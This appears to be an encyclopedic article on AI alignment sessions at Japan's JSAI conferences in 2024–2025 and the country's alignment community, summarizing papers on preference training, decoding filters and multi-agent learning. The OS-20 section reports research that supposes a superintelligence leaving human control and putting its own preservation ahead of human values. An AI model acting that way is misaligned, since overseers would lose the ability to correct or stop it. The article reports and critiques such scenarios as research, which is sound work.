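# AI alignment sessions at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2024–2025

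## The conference and Japan's alignment community before 2024

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) is Japan's main academic society for AI research. It was founded in July 1986 and aims to promote interdisciplinary research on AI, according to the press release in Washinmura's *Japan's Largest AI Academic Event* (2026). It holds a national conference every year. JSAI2024 met in Hamamatsu, JSAI2025 in Osaka and JSAI2026 in Gunma Prefecture.

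AI alignment, a newer subject at these meetings, is research on making AI systems act in line with people's intentions and human values. In Osaka, researchers held sessions on alignment and on the safety of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Some of the organizers belonged to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association of alignment researchers; JSAI's *OS-32* (2025) lists one of them under that affiliation. At the start of 2023, Japan had no such association, and few researchers there called their work alignment.

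### How the conference works

JSAI's invitation to sponsors, *2025年度 人工知能学会 全国大会（第39回）スポンサー募集のご案内* (2024), describes the conference as the annual meeting where AI researchers from all over Japan present their results. Attendance rose from 3,033 in Kyoto in 2022 to 3,567 in Kumamoto in 2023 and 3,803 in Hamamatsu in 2024. JSAI (2025) counted 946 presentations in 2024, two fewer than the year before. For the 2025 meeting in Osaka, JSAI (2026) counted 1,186 presentations, up about 25 percent, and 4,940 participants, up about 30 percent. JSAI (2026) advertised 1,389 presentations for the 2026 meeting.

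Apart from posters and the English-language international sessions, speakers can present in a general session (GS) or an organized session (OS). For a general session, an author submits a paper under one of eleven subject areas, such as machine learning or agents, and the programme committee groups the accepted papers into sessions. Each organized session is built around a theme, and JSAI's *2025年度 人工知能学会 全国大会（第39回）開催案内* (2024), the call for the Osaka conference, reserves this format for emerging and interdisciplinary topics that do not fit into a general session.

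Organizers had to propose themes for the Osaka conference by 15 November 2024. The conference committee judged each proposal on its feasibility and its fit with the society's purposes. Any author could then name an accepted session when submitting a paper. Organizers chair their sessions, but the programme committee formally decides which papers to accept. A paper can end up in a general session if the organized one is full or the paper strays from its theme. JSAI may reject a session whose talks all come from one company or laboratory. A theme that has run for three or more years can be proposed again only if it filled at least two sessions in its latest year. If two proposals are similar, JSAI accepts one rather than merging them. JSAI (2025) kept essentially the same rules for 2026.

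An organized session is therefore modest evidence that a research community exists, since somebody has to propose the theme and more than one group has to submit papers. Based on the breakdowns in the two annual reports, presentations in organized sessions appear to have risen from 293 in 2024 to 407 in 2025, while those in general sessions rose only from 388 to 422.

JSAI selects conference papers lightly. Papers run to two to four pages, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 Japanese characters. Those for the 2025 general and organized sessions were due by 10 February, and JSAI promised decisions for 14 March, which left the committee about a month to review most of more than a thousand papers. The society's stated review criteria for international sessions include novelty and technical quality. For general sessions, the grounds for rejection it lists are formal: an abstract that omits the purpose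 or the results, or a paper in the wrong format. A JSAI paper is best read as an early report of research, and its acceptance is weak evidence that the result is right.

After the conference, the papers go onto J-STAGE, Japan's public platform for academic journals. JSAI (2025) released 1,174 articles from Osaka there, all free to read. Each paper has a code that gives its place in the programme. For example, the prefix 3L6-OS-32 means the third day, room L, the sixth time slot and organized session 32.

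None of the conference's eleven subject areas was dedicated to alignment. The closest was "AI and society", which covered fairness, reliability, explainability, ethics and privacy, while artificial general intelligence was listed under basic theory. An organized session was the obvious way to bring alignment papers together.

### Alignment and the wider Japanese discussion

As the "AI and society" heading suggests, discussion of AI risk in Japan had mostly been about AI ethics, meaning the effects of AI systems on the people around them. A typical case is a hiring model that repeats the bias in its training data. Alignment research is about whether a system pursues the goals people intended, and it typically deals with problems such as a system that earns a high training score in a way nobody wanted. The concern grows with the system's abilities, because a more capable system can do more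 harm in pursuit of the wrong goal. The two fields overlap, and training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests belongs to both.

Definitions of alignment also differ on whose intentions count. Takahashi (2024) quoted two in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a talk he gave as chair of ALIGN. The first, from an interim international scientific report on AI safety, requires a system's goals and behaviour to match its developer's values and intentions. The second, from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, requires the system to act in "our collective interests". A system could meet the first and fail the second if its developer wants something that is bad for everybody else.

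Japan had an active debate about AI in general, which Takahashi traced to academic initiatives from 2015 onwards. The government followed with draft guidelines for AI research and development in 2017, principles for "human-centric" AI in 2019 and, in 2023, the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on rules for generative AI. In his account, the debate focused on immediate risks such as bias, copyright, privacy and fake news, with relatively little discussion of what more capable systems might do later, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

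An event at the University of Tokyo on 7 March 2023 brought companies together to share their experience of turning AI principles into practice, according to the organizers' report, 東京大学未来ビジョン研究センター's *「AIガバナンスの実践と課題の共有のためのネットワーキングイベント」開催レポート* (2023). Hiroaki Kitano of Sony gave the keynote, on "resilient and responsible" AI.

Some alignment work took place even inside JSAI. In 2023, Yoshinori Okamoto presented a paper on alignment at the society's study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In that paper, *汎用人工知能のアラインメントと人権(AI権)* (岡本, 2023), Okamoto divided one type of AGI into a model of the world, a problem-solving engine and an evaluation function, and proposed three rights for it: to stop evaluating, to stop solving problems, and to remain in a state without a distinction between subject and object.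 *AI Alignment and Constitution* (Okamoto, 2024) followed with an "Optimization Prohibition Theorem", which warns against alignment methods that rest on optimization and is proved under certain assumptions. These papers are closer to law and moral philosophy than to experiments on models. Outside the society, AI Safety 東京, a group in Shibuya, Tokyo, started in January 2023 and made a weekly seminar on the AI safety literature its main activity.

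### The Japan AI Alignment Conference of March 2023

On 11 and 12 March, four days after the University of Tokyo event, Conjecture and Araya held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in central Tokyo. Conjecture is an alignment start-up from London, and Araya is a Tokyo firm that works on AI and neuroscience. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the conference and some of the travel.

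The organizers wrote in Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* that they had planned for 30 to 40 people. Their moderate hope was to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on alignment, and their best case was a conversation that would continue in Japan without them. In the end, 65 people took part, 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online, and the organizers had to turn others away.

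The first day's sessions explained the subject. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda*, Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, gave a short opening talk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, then discussed AI safety in the West and in Japan with Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai. In the afternoon, Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, took questions. Participants then split into groups, including one on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. On the second morning, participants gave their own talks. *Event details*, the conference's web page, lists Hiroshi Yamakawa speaking on "digital sapience" and Kanai on consciousness and intelligence, topics not closely related to how to control an AI system.

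Conjecture judged that the event had met its aims. In a follow-up survey, 91 percent of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend, and nearly all respondents from Japan felt they knew more about alignment than before. What happened after the conference is better evidence of its success, since people tend to rate free events generously. Participants set up a Slack channel that soon had nearly 150 members, some began translating alignment texts into Japanese, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time.

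The organizers acknowledged that the introductory talk was too fast and too technical for its audience. They learned too late that RIKEN, the large national research institute, had its own event that weekend, so fewer Japanese participants came. They also acknowledged that the closing sessions, with everybody in one room, produced little, and that some people left without knowing where to look for funding. Participants who already worked on alignment probably gained no new research ideas, and one Western participant did not find the event helpful at all.

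Language and differing assumptions about AI caused more fundamental difficulties than planning did. Everyone spoke English, but not all were comfortable with it. Participants often said that the word "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese, which makes it harder to grasp intuitively what a "misaligned" system would be. Conjecture called the difference in assumptions an "ontology" barrier. Many Japanese participants seemed to start from the idea that AI would live in harmony with people. Conjecture traced this to Buddhist and Shinto-inspired assumptions under which a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, would be conscious and aligned by default. A senior researcher from RIKEN thought it "obviously impossible to control a superintelligence" but possible to live alongside one.

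This explanation deserves some caution because it is a visitor's theory about a national culture, based on a weekend and some earlier trips. An unfamiliar vocabulary and a badly pitched opening talk could equally account for part of what it explains. But the theory has some support from inside the Japanese community. Kadoi, who takes part in ALIGN, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Japanese discussions seem to expect an affinity with AI and robots. Kadoi shared that expectation, coming from what Kadoi called an animistic and polytheistic background. Okamoto's proposal of rights for AGI, from the same year as the conference, also starts from coexistence.

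Conjecture ended its review unsure whether a few students and companies would go on chatting about alignment without contributing to the field, or whether the group would grow and produce research.

### ALIGN and Japan AISI

The second forecast has been more accurate, at least about growth, mainly because of ALIGN. The network's leadership overlaps with the 2023 conference. Kanai is a cofounder, and Yamakawa and Ippei Fujisawa, a researcher at Araya, are directors. Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI for science at Keio University and RIKEN, is the chair, and the remaining director is Yusuke Hayashi, whose fields are physics and machine learning. The conference was not the only cause, since Takahashi had advised on the government's 2017 guidelines and written about scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018, long before Conjecture came to Tokyo.

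ALIGN's founding date is uncertain. Takahashi's slides of 30 June 2024 give it as September 2024, which was still in the future, yet they also show a board, study groups and about 100 active members on Slack. Either he meant the planned date of a formal establishment, or he wrote 2024 by mistake for 2023. Kadoi mentions a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment, with speakers from government, industry and academia. This was probably the event that Takahashi had announced for 9 September 2024, which slightly favours the first explanation, though organizations sometimes celebrate their founding late. Takahashi described ALIGN's legal form only as a non-profit organization in Japan.

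By the time of that talk, the government had set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI). According to the institute's *AIの戦略を支えるAIセーフティ* (2024), it opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It studies methods and standards for evaluating AI safety, in which it includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It does not carry out research and development itself.

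ALIGN set out to do research, build a community and speak to the public. Its stated purpose is to create an "ecosystem" of researchers and practitioners who will help society integrate AI harmoniously. Takahashi argued for this on the grounds that Japan has many researchers and, as the only Asian member of the G7, a prominent role in international AI governance, but only a minor presence in alignment research. In the eighteen months after his talk, he aimed to make alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration" in Japan.

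A year later, Hayashi (2025) put the community at more than 290 members. That is probably a different measure from the 100 active members of 2024, and joining a community takes much less effort than writing a paper. Takahashi also listed academic societies among the bodies ALIGN hoped to connect, and JSAI was the obvious one in Japanese AI research.

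## Alignment at the 2024 conference in Hamamatsu

JSAI2024 ran from 28 to 31 May 2024 at Act City Hamamatsu and online, according to a call for papers by 小山 of Nagoya City University. None of the 32 organized sessions has "alignment" in the English title given in *Artificial Intelligence Vol.39 No.6 (Nov. 2024)*, the issue of JSAI's journal that reviews the conference.

Several sessions covered topics close to alignment. OS-5 was about "human-in-the-loop" AI, in which people take part in a system's learning or decisions, and OS-21 was about "another AI ethics". The closest was OS-20, "How Do We Construct a Symbiotic Relationship between Humans and Integrated AI?" Other researchers presented alignment papers in the general sessions.

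### OS-20, on living with AI

OS-20 had two blocks, on the afternoon and evening of 29 May (JSAI, 2024). The organizers were Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, Akira Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji of Waseda University. Yamakawa is also a director of ALIGN. Kurihara spoke in Yokohama a month later as JSAI's president.

The JSAI proceedings contain nine papers from the session, and several draw ideas about AI from the brain. Hiromitsu Ota and colleagues listed the functions a system would need to interact emotionally at the level of rodents, whose brains are well understood. They expected a graph of these functions to make the system easier to interpret than an LLM, which can appear emotional without anyone knowing how. Yuko Nakagi and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched drama series, then compared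 the activity with the internal representations of LLMs. The LLMs' representations explained the activity better than those of older language models, especially for higher-level content.

Kurihara's group contributed papers on autonomous agents. Reo Kobayashi and colleagues gave an LLM-based agent "desire values" that shift with its surroundings. The agent chooses its own objectives to keep those desires in balance, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. They presented this as progress towards human-like planning. It also creates an alignment problem, because the agent can choose objectives that its users do not want.

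Kazuki Sasada and colleagues built two kinds of restraint, "manners" (complying with rules) and "morals" (following society's ethical standards), into a planning method for simulated agents, and found that the agents behaved more as moral people would. This is evidence that such concepts can work inside a planner, but weaker evidence about LLMs, which learn most of their behaviour from data.

When an AI agent acting on a person's behalf does something the person did not intend, the legal status of the act is unclear. Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN reviewed theories on this question and discussed whether a highly autonomous agent could have legal personality.

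*Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (Yamakawa and Hayashi, 2024) was the only paper in the session to address alignment by name. Yamakawa and Hayashi, both affiliated with ALIGN, wrote that current alignment methods impose human intentions and values on a system and have limits. They therefore asked whether a superintelligence that had left human control could still come to treat people well.

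The idea builds on Yamakawa's earlier paper, *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (2024). A superintelligence could dominate the world and push people into a subordinate role. But if it valued all sentient beings, whether or not they were useful to it, human welfare would probably be safe. The condition about usefulness matters because people might have little to offer a far more capable AI.

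Yamakawa acknowledged the objection that a superintelligence need not be altruistic. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yamakawa and Hayashi considered whether altruism might still arise naturally in a society of digital life forms. They also proposed making it more likely through "superintelligent ethics induction", and studying such guidance by simulating how a superintelligence and humanity might interact.

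This approach may not avoid the difficulty it starts from. If altruism arises naturally, there is little need to induce it. Otherwise, someone must shape the values of a system more intelligent than its makers and check that the shaping worked, which is much of the alignment problem again. Universal altruism might also disappoint people, because an AI that cared equally about all sentient animals could decide to restrict humans for the sake of the others.

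In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) proposed a field of research on how people could survive and live well after AI surpasses them, even if they cannot control it. They warned that a superintelligence might put its own preservation ahead of human values, with catastrophic results. An English version of the proposal, *Proposing the post singularity symbiotic researches*, acknowledges that somebody may yet find a way to control a superior intelligence, in which case the field's results might go unused. The best case for the research is therefore as insurance, and its value depends on how likely control is to fail and on whether anything people do beforehand would still influence the AI afterwards.

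Yamakawa and his co-authors hoped for coexistence with a superintelligence, and turned to that idea because they doubted that control would work. They treated a friendly superintelligence as something to work for. This differs from the view that Conjecture's organizers thought many Japanese participants held in Tokyo in 2023, that a superintelligence would be friendly by default.

### Alignment papers in the general sessions

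The general-session papers were about present-day models. On 30 May, in a session on AI and society (JSAI, *AI and Society*, 2024), Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki presented a test of whether language models understand Japanese words for character (*Creating Japanese VIrtue Dataset for AI Safety*, 2024). They noted that most research on teaching ethics to AI models is in English.

Their dataset draws on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that judges conduct by the character traits it expresses, such as courage or honesty. Each case pairs a sentence describing an action with a character trait, and the model has to decide whether the trait fits the action. For example, "honest" fits a sentence about a man who hands in a lost wallet, but "cowardly" does not. The researchers produced about 20,000 cases using the same method as an existing English dataset, which allowed them to compare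 the two.

Existing Japanese LLMs had difficulty classifying the cases correctly. This could be because they lack the moral concepts, because they are weak at Japanese vocabulary and inference, or for some other reason. The test also measures knowledge rather than conduct, so a model could label every act of dishonesty correctly and still deceive its user. The dataset is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a model's moral vocabulary than for certifying that the model is safe.

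On the last morning of the conference, Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi (2024) took the opposite approach in *AI alignment language*, proposing that developers state the ethics themselves. Their programming language, Align, had rules and structures for specifying an AI's goals, behaviour and decision criteria. Developers could also use it to design prompts that help an AI adapt to its surroundings. They were still designing and implementing the language, so it was not yet a tested method.

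The developer of a care robot, for example, might use such a language to state a goal (remind the patient to take medicine), a limit (never use force) and an order of priority (a doctor's instruction outranks a relative's). Other people could inspect these written instructions more easily than a habit learned from training data. But the patient may refuse the medicine for a religious reason, or a fire may break out during the reminder. Tamori and colleagues listed difficulties of this kind: how to represent the diversity of human values, how flexible the criteria should be, and what the AI should do in an unknown situation.

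Stating a goal clearly also does not make a system pursue it. Unlike a conventional program, which executes its instructions, an LLM interprets a prompt in ways that depend on its training. An alignment language could help people specify what they want better, but they would still need some other way to make the model do it.

Mitsuki Sakamoto and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to align large language models (LLMs). As they describe it, developers first fine-tune an LLM on examples. People then rank the answers it generates, which yields pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Developers use these preference data to train a reward model to score answers as people would, then train the LLM to produce answers that score well.

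Human rankings are expensive, so developers often take preference data from public datasets, in which other models wrote the answers. The reward model is then trained on one kind of text but has to score another, a mismatch known as distribution shift. To measure its effect, Sakamoto and colleagues created preference datasets with LLMs other than the one they were training, and ran the whole procedure on them. The resulting models were worse, so preference data from other models can harm training even when the rankings are sound.

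Gouki Minegishi, Yusuke Iwasawa and Yutaka Matsuo presented a paper closer to interpretability. They studied "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. One explanation for the delay is that the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, have to shrink overall. The researchers found instead that the delay disappeared when they started from the right subnetwork, a subset of the network's connections. Full networks with weights of similar overall size still took much longer. The researchers could also turn a memorizing network into a generalizing one by changing which connections it used, without altering the weights' values. They made no claim about safety, but the difference between memorizing and generalizing is relevant to it, because a model that has memorized good behaviour in training may not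 show it in a new situation.

### The governance forum in Yokohama

A month after the Hamamatsu conference, JSAI and ALIGN co-hosted a public forum on AI governance in Yokohama, on the opening day of the World Congress on Computational Intelligence. *Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), a flyer from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), lists nine hosts, also including RIKEN's AI centre and the Robotics Society of Japan. The organizers wanted to bring developers, users and policymakers together. Admission was free, and they planned to have AI translate the English talks into Japanese.

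The invited speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers concerned about advanced AI, and Akiko Murakami of Japan AISI. The event gave ALIGN a platform alongside long-established academic societies and a far wider audience than a conference session would have.

At this forum, ALIGN's chair, Koichi Takahashi, criticized Japan's focus on immediate risks. In the abstract on the forum's page, OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), he noted that Japan had opened the world's third AI safety institute but called the neglect of long-term risks a "missed opportunity". He said he and his colleagues had founded ALIGN in 2023 to address this neglect. The 2023 date suggests that the "September 2024" on his slides was an error.

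Takahashi stood to benefit from describing a gap that his own organization would fill, but the Hamamatsu programme is consistent with his view. It included organized sessions on real estate, digital games and earthquakes, but none with alignment in the title. Two of ALIGN's directors wrote the OS-20 paper that dealt most directly with long-term risk.

In the last part of the talk, Takahashi discussed "rethinking the scope" of alignment and safety research. The gap between a developer's intentions and people's collective interests can widen when many AIs interact.

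Kurihara's 2024 talk was titled *Alignment Difficulty of Scaling Swarm-AI*. He works on multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence, in which many fairly simple units produce complex behaviour together, as ants do in a colony. The subtitle was a question about what would follow the current AI boom, the third.

Aligning a swarm is hard because good behaviour by each member does not guarantee a good result for the group. For example, navigation apps may each give their driver the fastest route, as intended, but together they can jam a quiet side street. Testing one app alone would not reveal the fault. Testing the whole group also gets harder as it grows, since ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other and a thousand form 499,500, not counting larger combinations.

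Work from Kurihara's laboratory in OS-20 shows one way such a group can form. Akifumi Ito and colleagues had an LLM break an abstract task into smaller and smaller actions, then created an agent for each of the smallest ones and linked the agents into a network. According to the JSAI abstract, this replaced designing agents by hand, which had limited how far the method could scale. The researchers also found that a small number of verbs could express most of the smallest actions, which should make individual agents easier to check. But automatic design means that no person has thought through each agent's role in the network.

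### Superintelligence in the society's journal

Alignment reached JSAI's wider membership that autumn through a special issue on future societies with superintelligence in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.39 No.5 (Sep. 2024)*. Yamakawa and Hirotaka Osawa edited the special issue, which opened with a translated article by Bengio on quantitative safety guarantees and AGI alignment.

Most of the special issue came from a competition for scenarios of such a society, which had four selected entries and eight honourable mentions. One selected entry proposed alignment through a new "Japonism", and an honourable mention imagined 2050 with AI support that does not act as an agent. Kurihara, Takahashi, Ryota Kanai and Rafal Rzepka helped write the report on how the competition worked. Rzepka had also helped build the virtue dataset. Hayashi wrote about the awards.

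Scenarios of this kind help readers imagine what could go wrong or right, but they do not test any alignment method. The same issue included a roughly ten-page guide to AI alignment by Shota Arimichi in the journal's regular "My Bookmark" column. Two months later, the journal published an article by Satoshi Sekine and Hisami Suzuki on safety and benchmarks for LLMs.

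## The 2025 Osaka session organized by ALIGN's Yusuke Hayashi, and its organizers' 2026 session

A year after Hamamatsu, alignment had an organized session under its own name, OS-34, AIアライメント ("AI alignment"). It took place on 27 May 2025, the first afternoon of the Osaka conference, with five twenty-minute talks. JSAI's programme lists Hayashi of ALIGN first among the five organizers. The others were Kotaro Sakamoto of the University of Tokyo, Akifumi Wachi of the internet company LINE Yahoo, and Kenshi Abe and Tetsuro Morimura of CyberAgent, an internet company that develops its own Japanese language models.

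ALIGN's visible role in the session was organizing it, since no author of the five papers listed ALIGN as an affiliation. Two papers came from CyberAgent; Abe co-wrote both and Morimura co-wrote one. The other three came from RIKEN, Keio University and Kyoto University.

ALIGN's leaders were also active elsewhere at the conference. Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi reported on a separate session, "Toward Hopeful Futures: AGI Safety and Alignment", in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.40 No.6* (2025). Hayashi and Kotaro Sakamoto had a theoretical paper, *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy* (2025). Predictive coding is a theory in which a mind keeps predicting what it will sense and corrects its errors. The collective version adds something that several agents share, such as a language, which adds a term to the equations for how the agents update.

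### Two ways to align one model

Mitsuki Sakamoto, who had studied preference data for the Hamamatsu conference, returned to the subject in *Aligning Japanese Large Language Models through Self-Improvement* (Sakamoto, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025). Human rankings are expensive, so researchers often have an LLM produce the preference data, but they have mostly tested this in English, where data are already plentiful.

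The CyberAgent group started from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset for teaching models to respond well to inappropriate requests. Satoshi Sekine of the National Institute of Informatics listed it first among safety datasets in a talk that March, *大規模言語モデル（LLM）における安全性対策* (関根, 2025). He also showed a Japanese model that, when asked for an extremely cruel way to kill someone, replied "Of course!" and listed several. After training on 244 safety examples, the model declined.

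The same five CyberAgent researchers described their method in detail in another March paper, *大規模言語モデルのためのアライメントデータ合成手法の実験的評価* (2025). They used 762 of AnswerCarefully's 945 questions for training and kept 183 for evaluation. Each question has one safe answer, but preference training needs pairs of answers, so they compared two ways of producing the pairs. Both used CALM3, CyberAgent's 22-billion-parameter Japanese model.

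In one method, CALM3 wrote two new answers to each of the 762 questions, and a separate reward model picked the better one.

In the other method, CALM3 wrote both the requests and the answers. The researchers showed it five examples at a time and asked for about ten new inappropriate requests, each with a suitable and an unsuitable answer. They asked for varied wording, including casual speech, and for subjects such as prejudice, illegal acts and misinformation. They also told the model that the examples were only for training. After many rounds they had about 20,000 items, and removing duplicates and badly formatted output left 13,632.

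Either way, CALM3 learned from its own answers. This avoids the mismatch that Mitsuki Sakamoto and colleagues studied in 2024, which comes from training a model on other models' answers.

The researchers then trained CALM3 with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the step of training a reward model and adjusts the LLM on the pairs directly. For each pair, training tries to raise this quantity:

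log σ( β × [ log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the quantity is log 0.5, or −0.69. Suppose training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad answer half as likely. The bracket becomes log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. With the researchers' β of 0.1, σ(0.139) is about 0.535 and the quantity rises only to −0.63, so it can still rise a lot if the model moves further. If β were 1, the same change would raise the quantity to −0.22, leaving much less room to rise. A larger β therefore keeps the model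 closer to its starting point.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the good answer became half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, the score would be the same as in the example. DPO can therefore improve its score while making the good answer less likely.

Sakamoto and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to all 183 evaluation questions on a five-point scale. Both DPO models scored higher than the original CALM3. Four people also compared the models' answers to 20 of the questions with AnswerCarefully's own answers, and the researchers counted a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The model trained on self-made data averaged 0.550, higher than all the others, including one trained directly on the original 762 answers. The models did about as well as before on a general test of Japanese ability, so the safety training did not seem to have weakened their other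 skills.

In March, the researchers concluded that self-made data worked better than data labelled by the outside reward model. In the Osaka abstract, Sakamoto and colleagues called the two methods equally effective and didn't mention the March conclusion. The lead reported in March rested only on the human comparison. Four people judging 20 questions make 80 judgements per model, so an average of 0.550 means 44 points out of 80, where 40 would be a tie with the reference answers. A lead this small could easily be chance, so the Osaka abstract may just be a more cautious reading of similar results. It isn't necessarily a later correction, because Osaka papers were due by 10 February, before the March conference.

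Even if the lead was real, its cause is unclear. The self-made dataset was almost 18 times as large as the other and contained new questions, so the lead could have come mostly from quantity or variety rather than from who labelled the answers. A model that generates its own training data also passes on its own errors. If CALM3 fails to detect that an answer is subtly insulting, it may well present that answer as the suitable one.

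Retraining of this kind changes billions of numbers inside a model, and afterwards it is hard to explain how the model became safer. Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue of Keio University wanted a method that is easier to inspect. Their Osaka paper, *Designing Alignment Filters for Large Language Models with Existing Evaluation Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), is about a filter that leaves the LLM unchanged and intervenes while the model is writing. They had described such a filter in March, in *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* (宮岡 and 井上, 2025).

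An LLM writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Before the draw, the filter adds each likely token to the text so far and scores the result with an existing evaluation model. If a token lowers the score too much, the filter sets its probability to zero, and the LLM draws from the rest.

In the March experiment the evaluation model was a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive, negative and neutral a text is. The score h was the positive rating minus the larger of the other two. A text counted as "safe" if h was at least zero, so safe meant no more than positive in tone. The filter kept a token only if

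h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − α) × h(text so far)

The experiment set α to 0.6, so each new token had to preserve at least 40 percent of the score. Suppose the text so far scores 0.5, which makes the threshold 0.2, and the LLM is choosing among three tokens. The most likely token has a probability of 50 percent and would lower the score to 0.1, so the filter removes it, although the text would still be positive. The filter keeps the other two, which have probabilities of 30 and 20 percent and would leave scores of 0.4 and 0.25. It then rescales their probabilities to 60 and 40 percent, which preserves their ratio.

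The rule comes from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots, self-driving cars and drones within safe limits. A car under such a rule may approach a wall, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Similarly, the text's score can fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.08, but never below zero. If the score starts out negative, it has to rise. From −0.5, for example, the next token must bring it to at least −0.2.

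Scoring every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so Miyaoka and Inoue started with the most likely tokens and stopped once they had 30 acceptable ones. They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, a Meta LLM not trained to follow instructions, by having it continue 100 openings from Reddit posts. The filter reduced the share of texts that were not positive from 65 percent to zero. The average naturalness rating, given by GPT-4, fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and each step took about 21 percent longer.

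The researchers measured the fall from 65 percent to zero with the same classifier that ran the filter. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that readers would find the texts positive, let alone safe. One filtered text about "quality content pieces" suddenly breaks off to mention "a group of people I love spending time with", a phrase that seems to have raised the score without making sense. A sentiment filter could also pass cheerfully worded instructions for making poison, and might reject a doctor's sober warning.

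Miyaoka and Inoue would address the last problem by changing the evaluation model. A developer could use one that detects unethical content or attempts to bypass the LLM's safety training, apply the filter to a different LLM, or run several filters in a row. They also acknowledged a weakness that a better evaluation model would not remove. Because the text has to stay acceptable at every step, the LLM cannot write anything that begins badly and ends well, such as "I worry about your future, but you are doing quite well in the circumstances." They suggested having the filter look several tokens ahead.

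### Learners that affect each other

Abe's other paper in the session, *Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025), was about game theory. Its players gradually adjust their strategies while the game keeps changing in a regular cycle, as real-world conditions do with the time of day or season. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

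*Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium* (2025), a fuller version of the paper, works through a simple case in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time.

Learners do not settle there. If the second player shows heads too often, the first learns to show heads more. The second then does better with tails, the first follows, and so on in a circle. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of showing heads, the standard learning rule gives

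change in x = 2 × (y − ½), change in y = −2 × (x − ½)

The players' strategies circle the equilibrium at a constant distance and average one half each over time. Researchers often rely on this average because the strategies themselves never converge.

Fujimoto and colleagues then made the payoffs swing slightly. The prize for matching heads moved between 0.9 and 1.1, and the prize for matching tails moved the opposite way. This made the equilibrium swing between 0.475 and 0.525 for each player.

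The outcome depends on how fast the players circle relative to how fast the game changes. When they circle ten times as fast, they roughly follow the moving equilibrium. At a ratio of 3 to 2, their path is complicated, but it repeats and still averages one half. When the two speeds are equal, each cycle of the game pushes the players a little further out, as well-timed pushes send a child's swing higher. According to the paper's formula, their distance from the centre grows by about 0.11 per cycle in this game. After four or five cycles, one player would show almost only heads at one moment and almost only tails half a cycle later. A shift of 0.025 in the equilibrium is enough to cause this, and the average no longer settles at the equilibrium.

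Fujimoto and colleagues proved a more general result for two-player games with two actions each and any smooth cycle of payoffs. With some exceptions, the averages fail to converge whenever the learning speed is a whole-number multiple of the game's speed. A pure wave like the one in the coin game is an exception when the ratio is ten, because it has no faster components that match the players' learning speed. In simulations, the researchers saw the same drift in games with three and six actions.

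The Osaka abstract and its keywords do not mention alignment, and the researchers present the result as a contribution to the theory of learning in games. The work may have been included in the session because Abe was one of the organizers and also co-wrote the journal's report on a separate Osaka session, "Learning Theory Meets Game Theory".

Kazuya Horibe and Wataru Toyokawa of RIKEN made the connection to AI more directly in *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* (Horibe and Toyokawa, 2025). They argued that the social behavior of LLMs matters to society because LLMs have begun to change how people behave, and developers then train new LLMs on the data those people produce.

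In a donation game, a player can give something up so that another gains more than the giver loses. If everyone gives, everyone is better off, but each player is tempted to take without giving. Earlier research had suggested that cooperation evolved over generations among agents based on Anthropic's Claude, but not among those based on Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Horibe and Toyokawa examined how this happened. The agents' strategies were written texts, so the researchers could measure diversity by how similar the texts were. Claude's strategies converged on cooperation and became more alike with each generation, while Gemini's tended to stay diverse.

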